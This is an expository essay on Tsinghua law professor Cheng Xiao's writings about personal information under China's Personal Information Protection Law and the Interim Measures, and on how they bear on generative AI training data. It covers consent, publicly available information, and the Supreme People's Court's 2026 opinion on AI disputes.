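# Cheng Xiao on training data and personal information under China's Personal Information Protection Law

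## Cheng Xiao's work and the law that governs training data

Generative AI systems learn to produce text, images, sound or video from very large collections of existing material, much of it about identifiable people. A crawl of the public web collects names, telephone numbers, job histories and photographs, and chatbot logs contain whatever users have typed. In China, two instruments govern what developers may do with such information. The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since 1 November 2021, applies to personal information in general. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), in force since 15 August 2023, add rules for providers of generative AI to the public. The PIPL predates ChatGPT by a year, and its general terms leave much unsettled about when training is lawful. Cheng Xiao, a professor at Tsinghua University School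 of Law in Beijing, has written about those terms since before the law existed, and more recently about generative AI.

### From tort law to data law

Cheng came to the subject from property and tort law. Tsinghua University's faculty profile *CHENG Xiao* (2020) lists a 2003 doctorate from Renmin University, membership of the drafting committees for China's Property Law and Tort Liability Law, and books on mortgages, land registration and tort.

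Cheng's relevant writings begin with two articles on the Civil Code, which the National People's Congress adopted in May 2020. *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展* (2020), in the journal *Law and Economy*, explains how the Code changed the protection of personal information. *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度* (2020), in *Peking University Law Journal*, covers the uses that the Code permits without consent. After the PIPL took effect, Cheng addressed the liability of companies that process information jointly in *论个人信息共同处理者的民事责任* (2021), published in *The Jurist*. *论个人数据经济利益的归属与法律保护* (2024), in *China Legal Science*, addresses who owns the economic value of personal data. *个人信息范围的界定与要件判断* (2024), in a Wuhan University journal, addresses what counts as personal information. In March 2026, *Law and Economy* published *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026), on the liability of generative AI companies for damage to reputation.

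Only the last of these is about generative AI, and it deals with defamation. It describes how developers use training data but does not explain when they may lawfully use personal information for training. Much of what follows therefore applies Cheng's general argument to training.

### A personality interest in private law

Chinese civil law separates property, which an owner can sell outright, from personality rights, such as the rights to one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy, which stay with the person. Cheng groups a person's interest in personal information with the personality rights. In a 2020 article on the Civil Code's innovations, Cheng bases this on the Code's structure. Article 111, on personal information, directly follows the list of personality rights, and the detailed rules share a chapter with privacy in the book on personality rights.

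The drafters avoided the phrase "right to personal information". Some scholars and officials feared that a named right would give people too absolute a control over information and obstruct its flow. Cheng thought this fear was misplaced, since no country treats such a right like ownership, but called avoiding the phrase sensible because the content of the interest and the remedies for it matter, not the name. Cheng defines that content defensively, as legal protection against harm to people's person, property, dignity or freedom from the unlawful collection and processing of their information.

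The interest is also private in the legal sense. According to Cheng, an individual and whoever processes their information are equals in civil law, whether the processor is a ministry or a shop and whether it acts for administration or for profit.

This means that a company that wants to train a model needs permission from the individuals or from a rule of law. A contract with a website or a data broker is not enough, because neither can dispose of other people's interests. Article 992 of the Code bars people from waiving or transferring personality rights, and Cheng infers that someone who consents to a company's use of personal information keeps the rights to inspect, correct and delete it, and cannot sign them away in advance. Cheng's 2024 article on economic value adds that the personality interest covers the economic as well as the emotional side of personal data, and that it limits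 whatever property right a company has in its datasets. Cheng would neither leave all the value to the processor nor create a separate ownership of personal data for individuals.

In Cheng's article on reasonable use, the personality interest does not let individuals veto three kinds of processing: processing to protect the public interest, processing to protect the individual's own lawful interests, and reasonable processing of information that is already lawfully public. Web scraping depends heavily on the third.

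Other scholars doubt that private law is enough to protect personal information. Ding (2018), in *个人信息私法保护的困境与出路*, argued that information has public value when it circulates, that individuals often fare badly when they rely on private law, and that public regulation of risk should provide much of the protection. Cheng replied in 2020 that even administrative rules ultimately exist to protect people's personal and property interests, and that scholars had mistaken the interest in personal information for a public-law right partly because most of the earlier rules happened to be administrative.

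The PIPL then gave the other side new arguments. Zhang Xiang, in *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成*, points to the words "according to the Constitution", which the legislature added in the third draft, and argues for a fundamental right that shapes both public and private law. Wang Qinghua, in *个人信息权的体系化解释*, sees a public-law character in the statute's legislative basis, catalogue of rights and regulatory measures. Mei Xiaying, in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护*, accepts that individual interests are the statute's basic theme but warns that they can crowd out its other purpose, controlling social risk. Ye (2025), in *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护*, goes further, arguing that existing theory fits generative AI badly and that the state should use the law to restrain developers. Cheng's 2024 work still starts from the personality interest.

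The dispute matters most to a developer when someone claims damages. Zhang Xinbao (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, wants regulators to take the lead and would let a provider defend itself by showing that it met their requirements. Cheng's 2026 article, on reputation, gives compliance less weight. Under its approach, a provider that has met its statutory duties may still be liable if it could have prevented the false output with the technology of the time. If courts took the same approach to personal information, regulatory compliance would help a developer's defence but would not settle the case.

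### Where personal information enters a model

Developers first collect training data. One way is to use a crawler, which copies web pages, including staff directories, forum posts and news reports that mention people. Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, treats public personal data as an important source of training text but finds it unclear how much scraping is allowed. Where scraping would harm another firm's competitive interests, Wang proposes that the developer get licensed access through a programming interface instead. Developers can also buy or license datasets from publishers, platforms or brokers, and the people described in them may not know about the deal.

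Before training, people or software annotate the data by attaching labels, categories or attributes to individual samples. Cheng describes annotated sets of "lawfully obtained" data as the main kind of training material for large language models, but does not say there what makes obtaining the data lawful. Cheng worries that annotators' prejudices pass into the model. Annotation can also create new personal information, such as a label recording someone's illness or ethnicity.

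Users also supply personal information in their questions, which may contain their own medical history or a colleague's name. A developer may keep the conversations to improve a later model. Cheng notes that services increasingly remember earlier exchanges and adapt to a user's habits, which requires them to hold this kind of information.

Finally, a generative system can reproduce personal information in its output. Cheng cites an American analysis that distinguishes models composing new text from "extractive" generation, where the output comes directly from a third party's source. A system with web search enabled can also retrieve a page about someone and include its contents in an answer, even if the page was never in the training set. The output may also be wrong. In Cheng's example, a system lists a professor as an associate professor. The error does not damage the professor's standing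 enough to count as defamation, but Cheng holds that the professor may demand a correction under Article 46 of the PIPL. Here Cheng applies the PIPL directly to a generative system, though the article does not explain how a provider would correct a fact stored in the model's parameters.

### The PIPL: who must comply, and for what

Peng, Shao and Zheng (2023), in *China's Emerging Legal Regime for Privacy and Personal Information Protection*, write that the Chinese system rests on the Constitution, the Civil Code and the PIPL. The PIPL is the most detailed of the three on handling data. Its Article 4 covers information related to an identified or identifiable natural person and excludes anonymized information.

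The scope of that definition determines how much of a training set the statute covers. Cheng's 2024 article on scope argues for a narrower reading than the words might allow, in which information must both relate to a person and make that person identifiable. Cheng would judge the relation by the information's content, purpose and result, and also ask for some causal link to the person's rights and interests. For identifiability, Cheng would limit whose ability to identify the person counts and what means they may use. Without such limits, Cheng fears, the PIPL would become a law about everything. On this reading, a sentence is not personal information merely because it mentions a person, but deleting names does not necessarily take a text outside the statute.

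Processing information that falls within the definition requires a legal basis. Ning Yuan explains in *个人信息已公开"作为合法处理事由的法理基础和规则适用* that Article 13 makes consent the rule and adds five listed exceptions and a catch-all clause. The Civil Code's list of processing activities runs from collection and storage to use, transmission and publication, and Cheng reads it as open-ended and covering both manual and automated work. Scraping, storing, annotating and training would each count as processing, so a developer has to consider the legal basis before collecting data, rather than when the finished model goes on sale.

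The duties fall on the "processor", which in Chinese law means the party that decides why and how to process data. European law calls that party the controller and uses "processor" for the party that carries out the controller's instructions. Cheng's account changed with the legislation. Writing on the Civil Code in 2020, Cheng approved of a single term for both roles, arguing that a public body and the contractor it hires owe the same duties to the people concerned. Cheng's 2021 article on the PIPL defines the processor more narrowly, as the organization or individual that independently decides the purpose and method of processing. Parties that decide these together are joint processors and share liability for the harm they cause.

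In training, that definition covers the company that chooses the data sources and the purpose. Two companies that pool their data to build a model under a common plan would be joint processors. An annotation firm that only follows instructions would not be a processor under this definition, although the 2020 account would have covered it.

The PIPL also separates sensitive personal information from the rest. Sensitive information is information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property, and it includes everything about children under 14. The Civil Code had no such category. Cheng argued in 2020 that the coming statute should supply one, and proposed eight classes:

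- race or ethnicity
- religious belief
- political opinion
- biometric data
- genetic data
- medical and health data
- sex life and sexual orientation
- financial accounts

Cheng wanted to ban, in principle, the processing of eight kinds of sensitive personal information, with exceptions such as separate consent, meaning consent to that processing alone. The legislature adopted a special category but defined it differently, for example by including children's information, which was not among Cheng's eight. Wang Liming (2022), in *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题*, summarizes the resulting rule as requiring a specific purpose and separate consent. These extra requirements do not apply to ordinary personal information.

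This distinction is hard to maintain in a web-scale dataset. A crawler does not separate a diabetes support forum from a page of football results, and much of what it collects from the forum will be health information.

### The Interim Measures and their rank

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures in July 2023 with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Article 1 of the Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) lists the PIPL among the statutes they are based on.

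The Measures are departmental rules, and Cheng's 2026 article classes them that way, separately from statutes like the PIPL. This difference in rank affects the penalties. Under Article 21, the authorities punish a breach under the PIPL and the other statutes, and may use the Measures' own penalties only where these statutes provide none. The Measures' penalties range from a warning to an order to suspend the service. The Measures also do not create a new ground for using personal information in training. Article 7 requires consent or another circumstance laid down in laws or administrative regulations, which leads back to the PIPL.

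The Interim Measures can still matter in court despite their low rank. Cheng argues that when a provider breaches a legal duty meant to keep output accurate and lawful, the court should treat the breach itself as negligence, and he counts the Interim Measures among the sources of such duties. Cheng makes this argument about reputation, and the article does not extend it to the rules on personal information in training data.

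The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Their definition of a provider includes companies that supply the service through a programming interface, and Cheng notes that the provider may be the model's developer or a separate operator. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. The Measures therefore do not cover a laboratory prototype or a tool that a bank builds for its own staff.

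The exclusion in Article 2 applies only to the Interim Measures, and a departmental rule could not suspend a statute in any case. A laboratory that scrapes personal information for a model it never releases therefore still needs a legal basis under the PIPL.

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion to guide courts in disputes involving AI. According to *AI治理* (2026), a column in Caixin, the opinion covers using training data and processing personal information, builds on existing statutes, including the PIPL, and centres on fault-based liability. *明晰裁判规则让AI健康发展* (2026), a commentary in Legal Daily, adds that the opinion addresses liability for using AI to infringe personal information interests. Cheng's article from six months earlier also makes damages depend on fault.

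### The order of decisions

A developer, or a judge reviewing the developer's conduct, must first ask whether the people concerned consented to this use of their data and, if not, whether another legal basis in Article 13 applies. For scraped data, the most likely basis is prior publication, which applies only if the information was lawfully public and training stays within a reasonable scope. If neither consent nor prior publication applies, the developer can consider whether anonymization would take the data outside the PIPL, although collecting the raw data was itself processing. At every stage, as long as the information remains personal, the developer must limit how much it collects, secure the data, and respond to the people it concerns.

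## Consent, and why Cheng rejects legitimate interests as a basis

A developer must justify training on personal information under Article 13 of the PIPL. Cheng (2021), in an article on consent, *论个人信息处理中的个人同意*, starts from the premise that any processing intrudes on the individual's interest in personal information and is unlawful unless justified. Cheng accepts only two justifications: the individual's consent, or permission in a law or administrative regulation.

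### The seven grounds

Article 13 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text in China Daily, 2021) lists consent first, followed by six other legal bases for processing personal information. These six vary greatly in how useful they are for training.

1. **Consent.** This can cover training if the developer can reach the people concerned, as a chatbot company can reach its users.
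2. **Necessity for a contract with the individual, or for managing staff under lawful labour rules or a collective contract.** A user who pays a firm to tune a model on the user's own letters has made such a contract. A general-purpose model is another matter. Under the Chinese guidelines discussed in IAPP's *Practical considerations and insights on contractual necessity under PIPL*, processing is "necessary" only if it relates to the core basic part of the service and affects the individual as little as possible. A chatbot can answer a question today without the question going into next year's model.
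3. **Necessity for a statutory duty or function.** A public body might rely on this for a tool that its functions require. A commercial developer has no statutory duty to train a model.
4. **Public health emergencies, and urgent protection of life, health or property.** A model that forecasts the spread of an epidemic might qualify during the outbreak.
5. **News reporting and public scrutiny in the public interest, within a reasonable scope.** This protects journalism. It would be a stretch to apply it to a company that trains a chatbot on the journalism.
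6. **Publicly disclosed information, within a reasonable scope.** Most scraping depends on this ground.
7. **Other circumstances in laws or administrative regulations.** The national legislature or the State Council could add a ground for training here. The Interim Measures, as departmental rules, could not.

The list does not mention scientific research, product improvement or the processor's commercial interests.

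The choice of legal basis may be narrower still for sensitive information. Article 29 requires separate consent, and it is unclear whether a processor can avoid this by relying on another basis. Baker McKenzie (2025) describes consent as the default basis for such information, and possibly the only one.

### What makes consent valid

Cheng compares consent to data processing with a patient's consent to treatment. An operation injures the body, and the patient's consent makes the injury lawful. The first draft of the PIPL treated consent as a "declaration of intent", the civil-law term for a statement by which someone means to create legal rights and duties. The second draft dropped the phrase. Cheng thinks this was right because a person who consents merely allows the processor to do something that would otherwise be unlawful.

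This affects who can consent. Chinese law limits the contracts that minors can make alone, but a 14-year-old can consent to data processing. For younger children, a parent or other guardian must consent.

Article 14 requires consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit. Before processing, the company must tell people who it is, what information it will process, how and why it will do so, how long it will keep the information, and how they can exercise their rights. Consent obtained by deception, pressure or misleading statements is invalid. Cheng cites the Supreme People's Court's rules on face recognition, under which a company cannot rely on consent that it bundled with other permissions or made a condition of a service that does not need the face data. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as explicit consent. Spoken agreement does, but the company has to prove it, so Cheng recommends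 a written or electronic record.

The processor must ask for consent again if the purpose, the method or the kind of information changes. Cheng treats any processing beyond the scope of the consent as unlawful. Liu Quan (2021), in *论个人信息处理的合法、正当、必要原则*, would instead let a processor adjust its original purpose within what the individual reasonably expects.

Under Article 15, individuals can withdraw consent at any time. Cheng reads this right broadly, so that they need not give a reason, meet a deadline or compensate the processor. A contract term that restricts the right is void. Cheng rejects a proposal to make individuals pay for losses when their consent formed part of a commercial contract, because consent that is hard to withdraw would leave them without real control. But withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Cheng explains this as fairness to processors, which must be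 ready to lose consent at any moment.

Separate consent adds a further requirement in five situations:

- giving the information to another processor
- publishing it
- using images or identification data from cameras in public places for anything other than public security
- processing sensitive information
- sending information abroad

In these cases, Cheng writes, the processor must present the request separately so that people stop and think. One click on a long privacy policy is not enough. Where another law also requires written consent for sensitive information, Cheng would accept only a signature on paper, which few online services could collect.

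### Consent, licences and bought data

A developer that buys a dataset wants permission that the thousands of people in it can't easily withdraw, and a licence might provide that. Under Article 993 of the Civil Code, people can license their name or likeness. Under Article 1022, someone who has licensed their likeness for a fixed term needs a legitimate reason to end the contract early and may owe damages.

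In 2021 Cheng held that most other personal information could not be licensed. A celebrity can license the use of their face on a shampoo bottle, but Cheng saw no equivalent for an identity number, a medical record or a history of someone's movements. A licence is also an exchange, since one side grants a right of use and the other normally pays for it. A person who consents to processing receives no fee and grants the company no right of use, exclusive or otherwise. Cheng feared that turning consent into a trade would put the right to withdraw it in doubt.

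Cheng's 2024 article on the economic value of personal data gives licensing a larger role. It presents consent and licence as two ways for individuals to realize the economic interest in their data, with different legal effects and suited to different transactions. If this distinction were applied to training, an actor who sells a company the right to build a synthetic double would have negotiated a licence, while a chatbot user who ticks a box would only have consented and could withdraw that consent.

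Other scholars would treat the chatbot user's click as part of a contract too. *["以个人信息支付"模式的法教义学展开]* argues that users of "free" services pay with their information, so their consent becomes a contractual licence they can no longer simply revoke.

 

The reading in the article on paying with personal information would give developers more security. Yang Fang (2024), in *个人信息对价化交易的定性和法律适用*, also classifies these deals as licence contracts but keeps the right of withdrawal. In Yang's view, if a user withdraws consent, the company can end the service but cannot sue for performance or damages. This suggests that Cheng's fear in 2021 was overstated, since a contract can coexist with free withdrawal.

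Lin Huanmin (2022), in *个人数据交易的双重法律构造*, divides a data trade into two layers, the contract between the parties and the processing of the information, and judges the validity of each separately. A developer may therefore have a valid contract with a data broker for data it has no right to use. If the trade rests on consent, Article 23 requires the seller to tell people who will receive their information, what information will be shared and how the recipient will use it, and to get their separate consent, so consent to sharing data with advertisers would not cover sharing it with a developer to train a language model.

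According to Cheng, people can also withdraw consent after the sale, because the right to withdraw applies at every stage of processing. The developer can negotiate a refund from the broker for records it has to drop, but it cannot stop people from withdrawing. The developer should also obtain the consent records, since it will have to prove consent if someone challenges the training.

*个人数据的财产权归属* (2024) argues that companies should hold most of the property interest in personal data because the data has predictive value only in bulk. Even if companies owned the datasets outright, they would still need a legal basis under Article 13 to train on them.

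### Legitimate interests

Article 6(1)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a controller process data without consent for its own or a third party's legitimate interests, unless the individual's interests override them. In *处理者的合法利益不是个人信息处理的法律根据*, Cheng (2024) maintains that a processor's legitimate interests are not a legal basis for processing personal information in China.

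The statute and Cheng's earlier articles also support rejecting legitimate interests as a basis. Article 13 requires consent unless one of six other grounds applies, and none of them refers to the processor's interests. Cheng's 2021 article treats consent and statutory permission as the only possible bases, so under this view a company cannot justify processing by weighing the interests itself. The 2020 article on reasonable use has no category for the processor's own interests either.

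The drafting history supports the same conclusion. Shang Xixue (2020), in *超越私权属性的个人信息共享*, had urged the legislature to draw on the European clause and build a system in which individuals, companies and the state share interests in personal information. In the last round of drafting, the legislature added staff management to the list of grounds and clarified the ground for public information, according to *聚光灯下的新篇章* (2021), a commentary by the law firm Han Kun. It did not add legitimate interests, and by then the European clause was too well known for this to be an oversight.

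In Europe, AI developers can rely on legitimate interests, with conditions. The Court of Justice held in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate (Li 2024, *Latest Updates on The Legitimate Interest Ground for Processing Personal Data*). The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft from the EU's board of data protection authorities, warns controllers against treating the ground as a last resort or choosing it automatically. The controller must identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the individual's interests. Thomas Helbing's *Legitimate Interests (Article 6(1)(f) GDPR)* adds that the controller bears the burden of proof at all three steps and that individuals have a right to object. In December 2024 the board applied the same steps to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 and accepted that training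 can pass them, depending on the case. A European developer can therefore defend training without consent by showing that it weighed the interests properly, but on Cheng's reading a Chinese developer cannot.

The best case for a legitimate interests basis in Chinese law starts from the weakness of consent. Liu Quan observes that notice and consent have increasingly become a formality. Someone who clicks "agree" without reading may get less protection than someone whose interests the company must weigh in writing before processing their data. Zhang Zechen (2026) proposes such a basis specifically for generative AI in *欧盟法视角下正当利益规则的中国镜鉴*. Zhang would limit it to commercial settings, apply tests of interest, necessity and balance, and require companies to reduce risks and account for their decisions. Courts could then weigh the interests case by case.

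The main difficulty is that the company is the first to weigh the competing interests and has a stake in the result. People rarely know that their details are in a scraped dataset, so they are unlikely to object. Xu Ke (2024), in *论个人信息保护法的权衡体系及其实践展开*, accepts balancing but gives most of it to the state when individuals and companies cannot settle matters themselves. In Xu's account, the legislature sets the basic order of values, regulators write rules for different contexts and risks, and courts adjust in individual cases.

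Chinese courts already do some weighing of interests under Article 998 of the Civil Code, which lists factors for deciding liability when someone infringes a personality right. Cheng's article on reasonable use includes it among the rules on that subject. A court could use it to reduce a developer's liability to the individual if the training did little harm. The developer would still lack a legal basis for the processing, and a regulator could still act under the PIPL.

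Cheng's position is therefore convincing as a reading of the current law. It is weaker as policy, because Zhang's proposal has safeguards that clicking a consent box lacks. China could adopt that proposal without amending the PIPL, since the seventh ground lets the State Council add a basis for training by administrative regulation.

### Consent at web scale

The practical objection to Cheng's view is that companies cannot ask everyone whose data is on the internet for consent. At a forum in Jinan in September 2026, Gai Weilin, an executive at a Chinese communications technology company, called user-by-user consent for web-scale training unrealistic and separate consent for sensitive information harder still, according to China Youth Daily's *当AI吞下海量个人数据 隐私保护遇上新考题* (2026). Gai also said that the purpose and scope of collection are difficult to fix in advance because the goals of training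 are open-ended. That would be a problem even for a company that could contact everyone, because consent is valid only if people know what they are agreeing to.

Zheng Xiaojian and Zheng Hairong (2025) argue in *论个人信息保护中同意规则的弱化适用* that consent should no longer be treated as the general rule. They see it as one justification among others, and hold that whether processing is lawful depends on wider legal requirements.

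Cheng's 2021 article predates ChatGPT and does not discuss web-scale training. Cheng acknowledges that people often do not know what information they generate and that companies leave them little choice but to stay or leave, and takes this as a reason to insist on genuine consent. By that reasoning, the expense of asking for consent does not exempt a developer from needing it for training data. A developer that cannot ask must rely on another ground, most likely the one for public information, or leave the data out.

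### Training on a chatbot's conversations

Suppose a company has collected conversations only to run its chatbot and now wants to use them to train the next model. Training is a new purpose. If the company originally relied on consent, Article 14 requires it to ask users again. If it relied on its contract with users, that basis covers answering their questions but probably not building a new product. Liu's test of reasonable expectations might help if users expected training, but a company that said it collected conversations only to run the service would struggle to show that.

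So the company asks users for consent, explaining in plain words that it wants to train models on their past conversations and offering an unticked box. Users who refuse keep the service, because Article 16 of the PIPL forbids a processor from denying service over a refusal unless the service needs the data.

If a conversation mentions an illness or a user's sexual orientation, the company must get separate consent or remove the conversation from the training set. If a user is under 14, a guardian has to consent. A user who describes a colleague's depression can consent for themselves but not for the colleague, so the company needs to remove that passage or find another basis for using it.

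Since 15 July 2026, companion chatbots have also been subject to interim measures on services that simulate a human personality for continuing emotional interaction. Article 16 of the measures, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), requires separate consent to train on conversations that are sensitive personal information, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Users must also be able to delete their chat history. The measures exclude customer service and work assistants that involve no such interaction, but those services still need separate consent under the PIPL if they rely on consent to train on sensitive information. Training on ordinary conversations still requires a legal basis under Article 13 of the PIPL.

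Suppose 100,000 users agree in March, the company trains the model in April, and 2,000 of them withdraw in June. The April training remains lawful under Article 15 if the consent was valid. From June the company must stop using those users' conversations and remove them from the next model's training data. It cannot charge the users for the removal. If someone withdraws during a training run, the completed part stays lawful, but the company has no consent for further passes over that person's data.

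Cheng's rules on withdrawal do not settle what happens to the model trained in April. If its parameters still contain personal information, the company may be storing that information and using it every time the model runs. The fact that the training was lawful at the time would not justify this after June.

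## Training on information that is already public

A developer that cannot ask people for consent will usually rely on the sixth ground in Article 13 of the PIPL, which covers information that is already public. This ground is important because public web data is the main source of training data for large models, as Li Mingxuan (2025) notes in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用*. The PIPL still applies to public personal information, but developers can process it without consent if they meet certain conditions.

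### The conditions in the two statutes

The Civil Code came first. Under Article 1036, a party that reasonably processes lawfully public information bears no civil liability, unless the person explicitly refused or the processing harms their major interests. Article 27 of the PIPL turns this defence into a rule for processors. A developer has to answer four questions about each item:

1. Did the person publish the information, or did it become public lawfully in some other way?
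2. Does training on it stay within a reasonable scope?
3. Has the person explicitly refused?
4. Would the processing have a major effect on the person's rights and interests? If so, the developer needs consent after all.

The last condition is stricter in the PIPL. Under the Civil Code, the test is whether processing harms major interests, which a court can judge afterwards. The PIPL requires consent if processing would have a major effect, so the developer has to assess the risk before training begins.

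Liu Xiaochun (2022), in *已公开个人信息保护和利用的规则建构*, describes the result as an opt-out because the law narrows people's power to decide how their public information is used, leaving them only the power to refuse. Liu adds that Chinese courts had already decided a fair number of cases on public information but had not agreed on how to apply the rules.

### Cheng's account of reasonable use

Cheng's 2020 article on reasonable use permits three classes of processing without consent, but two of them offer a commercial developer very little. One is processing for the individual's own benefit, such as when doctors need an unconscious patient's medical history. The other is processing in the public interest, which for Cheng can include research that serves the public but not a private research project. Cheng also wants legislation to spell out the permitted cases.

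Cheng justifies the exemption for public information largely on economic grounds, because processing it freely helps information circulate and so benefits the digital economy. But Cheng sees the exemption as a limit the legislature places on a personality interest, and does not think people give up that interest when they publish something. They can still refuse to have the information processed, and processors may not use it however they like.

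Cheng counts information as public if unspecified people can find it by lawful means. An interview that anyone can find with a search engine is public, but a post on WeChat Moments is not, because only the author's contacts can see it. Leaked information never counts as public, even if many people have read it.

The state makes some personal information public. Company filings name shareholders and show how much capital they paid in. Published judgments keep a party's name, sex, date of birth and home district, but the court must delete home addresses, bank accounts and health details. If a crawler finds a diagnosis in a judgment, the court has probably made a mistake, and by Cheng's reasoning the developer could not treat the diagnosis as lawfully public.

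Ning Yuan also defines "public" as open to unspecified third parties. *论相对公开个人信息的合理使用* calls such an absolute reading a mistake, because people often disclose things to a limited audience. The article would allow some use of this "relatively public" information if it was lawfully disclosed, subject to a duty to notify and limits on the processing. Cheng's definition is easier for crawler operators to follow because it rules out friends-only pages. A forum that anyone can join for free is less clear, but it is probably public under Cheng's wording.

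Cheng lists life, body, liberty and property among the major interests. In Cheng's example, a company combines lawfully public sources into a profile of someone, who then suffers racial or sexual discrimination as a customer. Training a language model on the same pages need not profile anyone, but selling the model as a tool for screening tenants would be much closer to Cheng's example.

### What carries over to the PIPL

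The 2020 article predates the PIPL and does not discuss AI training, so applying it to a crawler is an inference. Much of it carries over easily to the PIPL, which uses the same two categories: information that people publish themselves and information that is otherwise lawfully public. Cheng had also argued that reasonable use is lawful, so regulators and prosecutors cannot punish it either. The PIPL confirmed this when it made public information a legal basis for processing.

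Cheng wrote in 2020 that a processor could in principle use public information without informing the person or obtaining consent, but Article 13 of the PIPL waives only consent. Article 17 separately requires processors to inform people, with exceptions in Article 18, and neither article exempts information just because it is public. A developer that relied on Cheng's 2020 paper to scrape public information without informing people would be taking a risk.

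The 2020 account also does not treat sensitive information separately. The legislature did not follow Cheng on every point. Cheng opposed a separate legal ground for processing information when a contract requires it, arguing that anyone willing to sign the contract has already agreed to the use of their information. The legislature still included that ground in the PIPL.

### The dispute over "reasonable scope"

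People put their job history online so that clients or employers will find them. Training a language model on that history serves a different purpose, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether this use can still fall within a reasonable scope.

Ning holds that the purpose of processing must objectively match the purpose of disclosure, though the processor may make a profit. Ning bases the exemption for information that people publish voluntarily on their presumed consent. Such consent to chatbot training is hard to presume from someone who wrote a web page in 2009.

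Zhang Xinbao would solve this by interpreting the purpose of disclosure broadly enough to include training. This follows from a broader view that the law should encourage innovation and so should be lenient at the training stage. For information that is not public, Zhang would still require consent but would relax the limits on purpose and adjust the rules on notice. In return, providers would have to fulfil their security duties strictly. Individuals would keep their claims against providers, as far as is technically possible, and regulators would do most of the enforcement.

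Huang Pei (2024), in *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制*, thinks generative AI can hardly meet the existing "reasonable scope" test under either of two readings. One ties processing to its original purpose, and the other requires it to suit the context in which the information appeared. Huang therefore proposes reshaping the rule on public information.

Zhang and Huang both want training to go ahead, but they disagree on whether the existing rule can be interpreted to allow it. Huang's position seems stronger. If the purpose of a staff page includes training by a company the staff member has never heard of, it is hard to see what that purpose would exclude. But Huang's approach leaves developers without a secure legal basis until someone changes the rule.

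Cheng's 2020 article measures reasonableness differently, so it does not fit neatly between them. Cheng requires that the use serve the aim for which the law permits it, and that the processor choose the mildest means of achieving that aim. For public information, the aim is circulation and economic use, rather than the individual's purpose in publishing it. Training could well serve that aim, which brings Cheng closer to Zhang. But the requirement of mildest means moves Cheng away from Zhang, because a developer that wants a model to learn how people write about accountancy does not need the accountants' mobile numbers. Cheng wrote the article before the PIPL, so it does not establish how Cheng would read the statute's phrase "reasonable scope".

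### The Supreme People's Court's Opinion

Under Article 6 of the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), the Opinion of 7 September, training a model on lawfully public personal information generally does not infringe a person's interests in personal information if the training stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not explicitly refused. Where the effect on individual rights is major, the developer must obtain consent as the law requires.

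Article 6 also tells judges what to weigh when they decide whether the scope was reasonable:

- whether the processing is necessary and appropriate, given its purpose and what the model does
- the type and sensitivity of the information, and the possible effect on the person
- the context in which the person published it, and the uses they could reasonably expect

So the court does not accept the view that training almost never qualifies. It does not fully adopt Zhang's loose reading either, because a judge still has to ask what the person could have expected. The word "generally" also means a judge can still find against a developer in an unusual case. The call for necessary and appropriate processing resembles Cheng's condition of mildest means, although Cheng was writing about the Civil Code six years earlier.

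The court's reasons are practical. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), in People's Court Daily, explains that AI needs so much training data that using public personal information is unavoidable. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, presented the rule as balancing personal information against the growth of the industry, according to China Youth Daily's report on the Opinion (2026). Judges had also struggled with "reasonable scope", according to *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) in People's Court Daily. The article quotes a member of the court's adjudication committee as saying that the Opinion should give clearer rules and lead companies and courts to handle personal information more carefully.

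The same committee member called the Opinion a "normative document". Its number is Fa Fa [2026] No. 10, while the court's formal judicial interpretations, which have legal force, carry the prefix Fa Shi. The Opinion took effect the day it was released, and lower courts will very likely follow it, but it cannot amend the PIPL. Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, stresses in *规则转译* that the Opinion applies existing law and does not create separate rules. Article 6 also covers only civil liability, so a regulator could still take a stricter view of the same scraping.

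The Opinion's general preference for fault-based liability also gives developers only limited protection. Article 3 leaves statutory presumptions of fault in place, and Article 69 of the PIPL contains one, so if unlawful training causes someone harm, the developer has to prove that it was not at fault.

The court's Opinion has no copyright rule on training on other people's works without permission because its drafters disagreed so strongly about it, China Youth Daily reports. Training on a blog post may therefore pass the test for personal information and still expose the developer to a copyright claim.

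### Public faces and voices

Article 4 of the Opinion has a separate rule for voices. People can sue if someone uses their voice as training material without consent and generates a recognizable synthetic voice that imitates their timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Because the rule requires both training and imitation, a company that trains a transcription model on podcasts and produces only text seems to fall outside Article 4 and has to justify its training under Article 6.

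Article 4 lets people sue over the use and publication of a digital figure that others can recognize as them, if they did not consent. For faces, it covers only output and does not mention training on photographs. But biometric data is sensitive personal information, for which the PIPL requires separate consent, at least when consent is the legal basis.

You Yunting (2026), an intellectual property lawyer, sets out two readings in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*. On the strict reading, faces and voices are biometric data wherever they appear, so a developer needs separate consent to use them even if they are public. On the contextual reading, a holiday snapshot is ordinary personal information, and it becomes sensitive when someone uses it to identify or degrade the person in it, for example by generating a picture of them in a swimsuit.

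You thinks the court prefers the contextual reading but could not say so openly because of the statute. According to You's summary, the court warns in its explanatory text that requiring consent for all public information would create great technical and commercial obstacles for the industry. The court also asks developers to take more care with public faces, medical details and records of people's movements, and leaves judges to assess the risk in each case. Wang Liming gives the contextual reading some support, since Wang would decide what is sensitive mainly by the statutory standard but would also consider context.

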